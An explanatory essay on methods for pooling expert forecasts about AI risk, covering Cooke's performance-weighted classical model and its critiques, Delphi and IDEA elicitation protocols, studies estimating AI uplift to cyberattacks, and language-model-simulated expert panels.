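The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, so taking the median improved accuracy far more than choosing whom to ask. But taking the median couldn't correct the AI forecasts, because nearly everyone had made the same mistake.

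### Testing the experts first

Giving all experts the same weight seems wasteful if some are better than others. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the late 1980s, weights them by their answers to test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the true values or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them when they answer.

For each test question, an expert usually states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If sₖ is the share that actually fell in bin k, pₖ is the share that should have, and N is the number of test questions, the organiser calculates

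T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The calibration score is the p-value for T, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose there are 20 test questions, with an expert's misses split evenly between too high and too low:

| True values outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

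An expert could be calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser picks the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the test questions.

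According to *Expert elicitation*, fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate on such tests.

The model pools whole probability distributions, which can give a very different answer from averaging the experts' percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think almost impossible. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a real case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the true figure of 200.

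### How good is the record?

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. In each study, they weighted experts by their performance on about 80% of the test questions, scored the panel's combined answers on the rest, and repeated this for different splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that the differences in performance between real experts were much too large to be luck.

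That is a strong record, but the scoring method favours the model. Earlier comparisons favoured it more because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, they scored the pools with the model's own formula on the same questions used to set the weights. Splitting the questions avoids this reuse, but the pools are still scored with the model's formula. On the questions held back, performance-weighted pools were slightly less well calibrated than equally weighted ones, and won because their ranges were narrower. Someone who cares more about calibration might prefer equal weights.

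Cooke and colleagues also compared the accuracy of point forecasts, which the formula doesn't reward. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of their best performance-weighted pool. They call this a 65% reduction, but the pool's errors were only 39% smaller. Most of that improvement came from pooling whole distributions, which cut errors by 32% even with equal weights. Performance weights cut the remaining error by about 12%.

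Other critics object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts might gain by misstating their beliefs. They also object that the weights depend heavily on which test questions the organiser chooses. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* adds that the evidence for performance weights comes from estimates of quantities, not from probabilities of events. Many forecasts about AI risk are probabilities of events.

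*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo 2026) shows that the p-value assumes independent test questions. This is the newest criticism, and it applies directly to AI. If the questions share a cause, one surprise pushes many true values into the same bin, making a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Adding questions doesn't fix this, much as adding forecasters doesn't remove a shared error. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than about 15 independent questions.

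Test questions about AI benchmarks, like those in the tournament, would probably be more closely related than that. At a correlation of 0.5, Calleo's limit falls to about seven. An organiser who tested experts on benchmark scores from one year would mostly learn who had expected fast progress that year. A better test would mix subjects, such as benchmark scores, adoption figures and unpublished results of laboratory trials. The laboratory study identified its most accurate fifth using questions about only one experiment.

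### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

Survey organizers can use test questions to decide how much each expert counts, and structured protocols to try to improve the experts' answers. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts estimate privately, read an anonymous summary of each other's answers and reasons, and estimate again. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a version of it in 2020 to rank research topics in AI forecasting, and 15 of the 32 experts they invited took part.

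Recent work on AI risk uses the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make an estimate, talk to one another, and then estimate again. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the organisers don't ask the experts to agree. A formula then combines the final answers. Experts usually give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Asking them to state their confidence is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

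In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the protocol in a two-hour workshop. They showed cybersecurity experts five hacking tasks from Cybench, one at a time. For each, the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware if that task was the hardest its language model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

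Only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and they disagreed widely. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts because discussions after the workshop showed that they had misread the question, even though the protocol was designed to remove ambiguity. The pilot did divide the work sensibly. Professional forecasters in another study had supplied the starting figure, a 25% chance of success without AI, and the specialists estimated only how much AI would change it.

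A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached estimated the effect of AI on one of these, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Superforecasters ran the discussion. A full set of answers was 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and each estimate came with a range and written reasons.

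The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they perhaps should if they know they are outliers. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts evidently adjusted their confidence to the disagreement around them while others hardly did.

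For the other eight attacks, a language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates. On the ransomware attack, where its estimates could be compared with human ones, its probabilities were within 6% on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used language models for the whole protocol, including the mediator, because a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months. Given the other systems' results, their panels predicted a missing system's score on cybersecurity benchmarks very well. The panels also agreed with human panels on most quantities. Lorenz and Fritz traced one disagreement about ransomware to an ambiguous question, reworded it and ran the panel again, which is hard to do with busy people.

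Five experts simulated by one model are likely to share most of their errors, though. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts varied less than real ones, and by the variance formula, when the correlation between forecasters' errors (r) is high, averaging five forecasts is only slightly more accurate than using one. The ranges given by Lorenz and Fritz's panels on the benchmarks contained the true value only 39–80% of the time.

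Discussion among people can raise r too. It clears up misunderstandings, but it also exposes everyone to the same arguments, and a persuasive wrong one moves the whole group. On the tournament's question about spending on AI training, the experts' forecast moved away from the truth over months of debate. The IDEA protocol keeps the private first estimates, so organisers can score both rounds if the outcome becomes known. Most of these AI risk estimates can't be scored this way, because nobody can observe the chance that a hypothetical gang succeeds with a hypothetical model. Evidence that discussion improves accuracy therefore comes from other subjects.

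It also isn't clear who should sit on such panels. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who thought that useful estimates need people with deep knowledge of both the subject and AI, and that such people are very rare. They left open whether superforecasters could judge, for instance, how much a given language model ability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

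### Scoring the pool with and without specialists

Comparing the accuracy of specialists and generalists doesn't show how much specialists add to a combined forecast. Pooling two equally accurate groups helps a lot if their errors differ, but hardly at all if they make the same errors. The tournament found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, which is consistent with either case.

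A direct test would use resolved questions that both groups answered before seeing each other's forecasts. The organiser pools everyone's answers and scores the result, then removes the specialists and scores it again on the same questions. What specialists add is the average of

(Brier score without specialists) − (Brier score with specialists)

Removing the specialists makes the pool smaller and noisier, so a fair test of what they add replaces them with the same number of extra generalists. The organiser has to use the same pooling rule for both pools and should choose it before seeing the outcomes.

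The published tournament figures allow a rough test of combining the two groups' forecasts on individual questions. On the Olympiad question, adding the experts' forecasts to the superforecasters' improves the Brier score from 0.955 to 0.894. On the price of renewable hydrogen, the superforecasters' median was $3.00 too low, and averaging it with the experts' median makes it $3.50 too low. These opposite results are little help in predicting whether adding experts would improve the forecast on another question.

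Nobody seems to have published the full test for human specialists on AI questions. The closest study is Alur and colleagues' comparison of their AI forecaster with market prices, on questions about politics, economics, technology and other subjects. They looked for the mix of the two sources with the best Brier score, then tested it on questions they had not used to choose the mix.

| Question set | AI forecaster alone | Market price alone | Both |
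|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

In the heavily traded markets, the AI forecaster was less accurate than the market price, but averaging the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI forecaster, was more accurate than the price alone. On the ForecastBench questions, the price was less accurate than the AI forecaster, and adding it to the AI forecast didn't improve accuracy. A specialist survey that is less accurate than superforecasters could likewise improve a combined forecast or not, and the only way to find out is to score the combination.

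The Forecasting Research Institute already has suitable data from the tournament, but probably not enough. Suppose specialists improve the Brier score by 0.01 on average, and the improvement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average gain would then reach twice its standard error at 100 independent questions. The tournament has 38 resolved questions. Only some are about AI, and those aren't independent because their outcomes share a cause. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could have enough resolved questions in a few years, but its current design would measure what experts in general add rather than the contribution of specialists.
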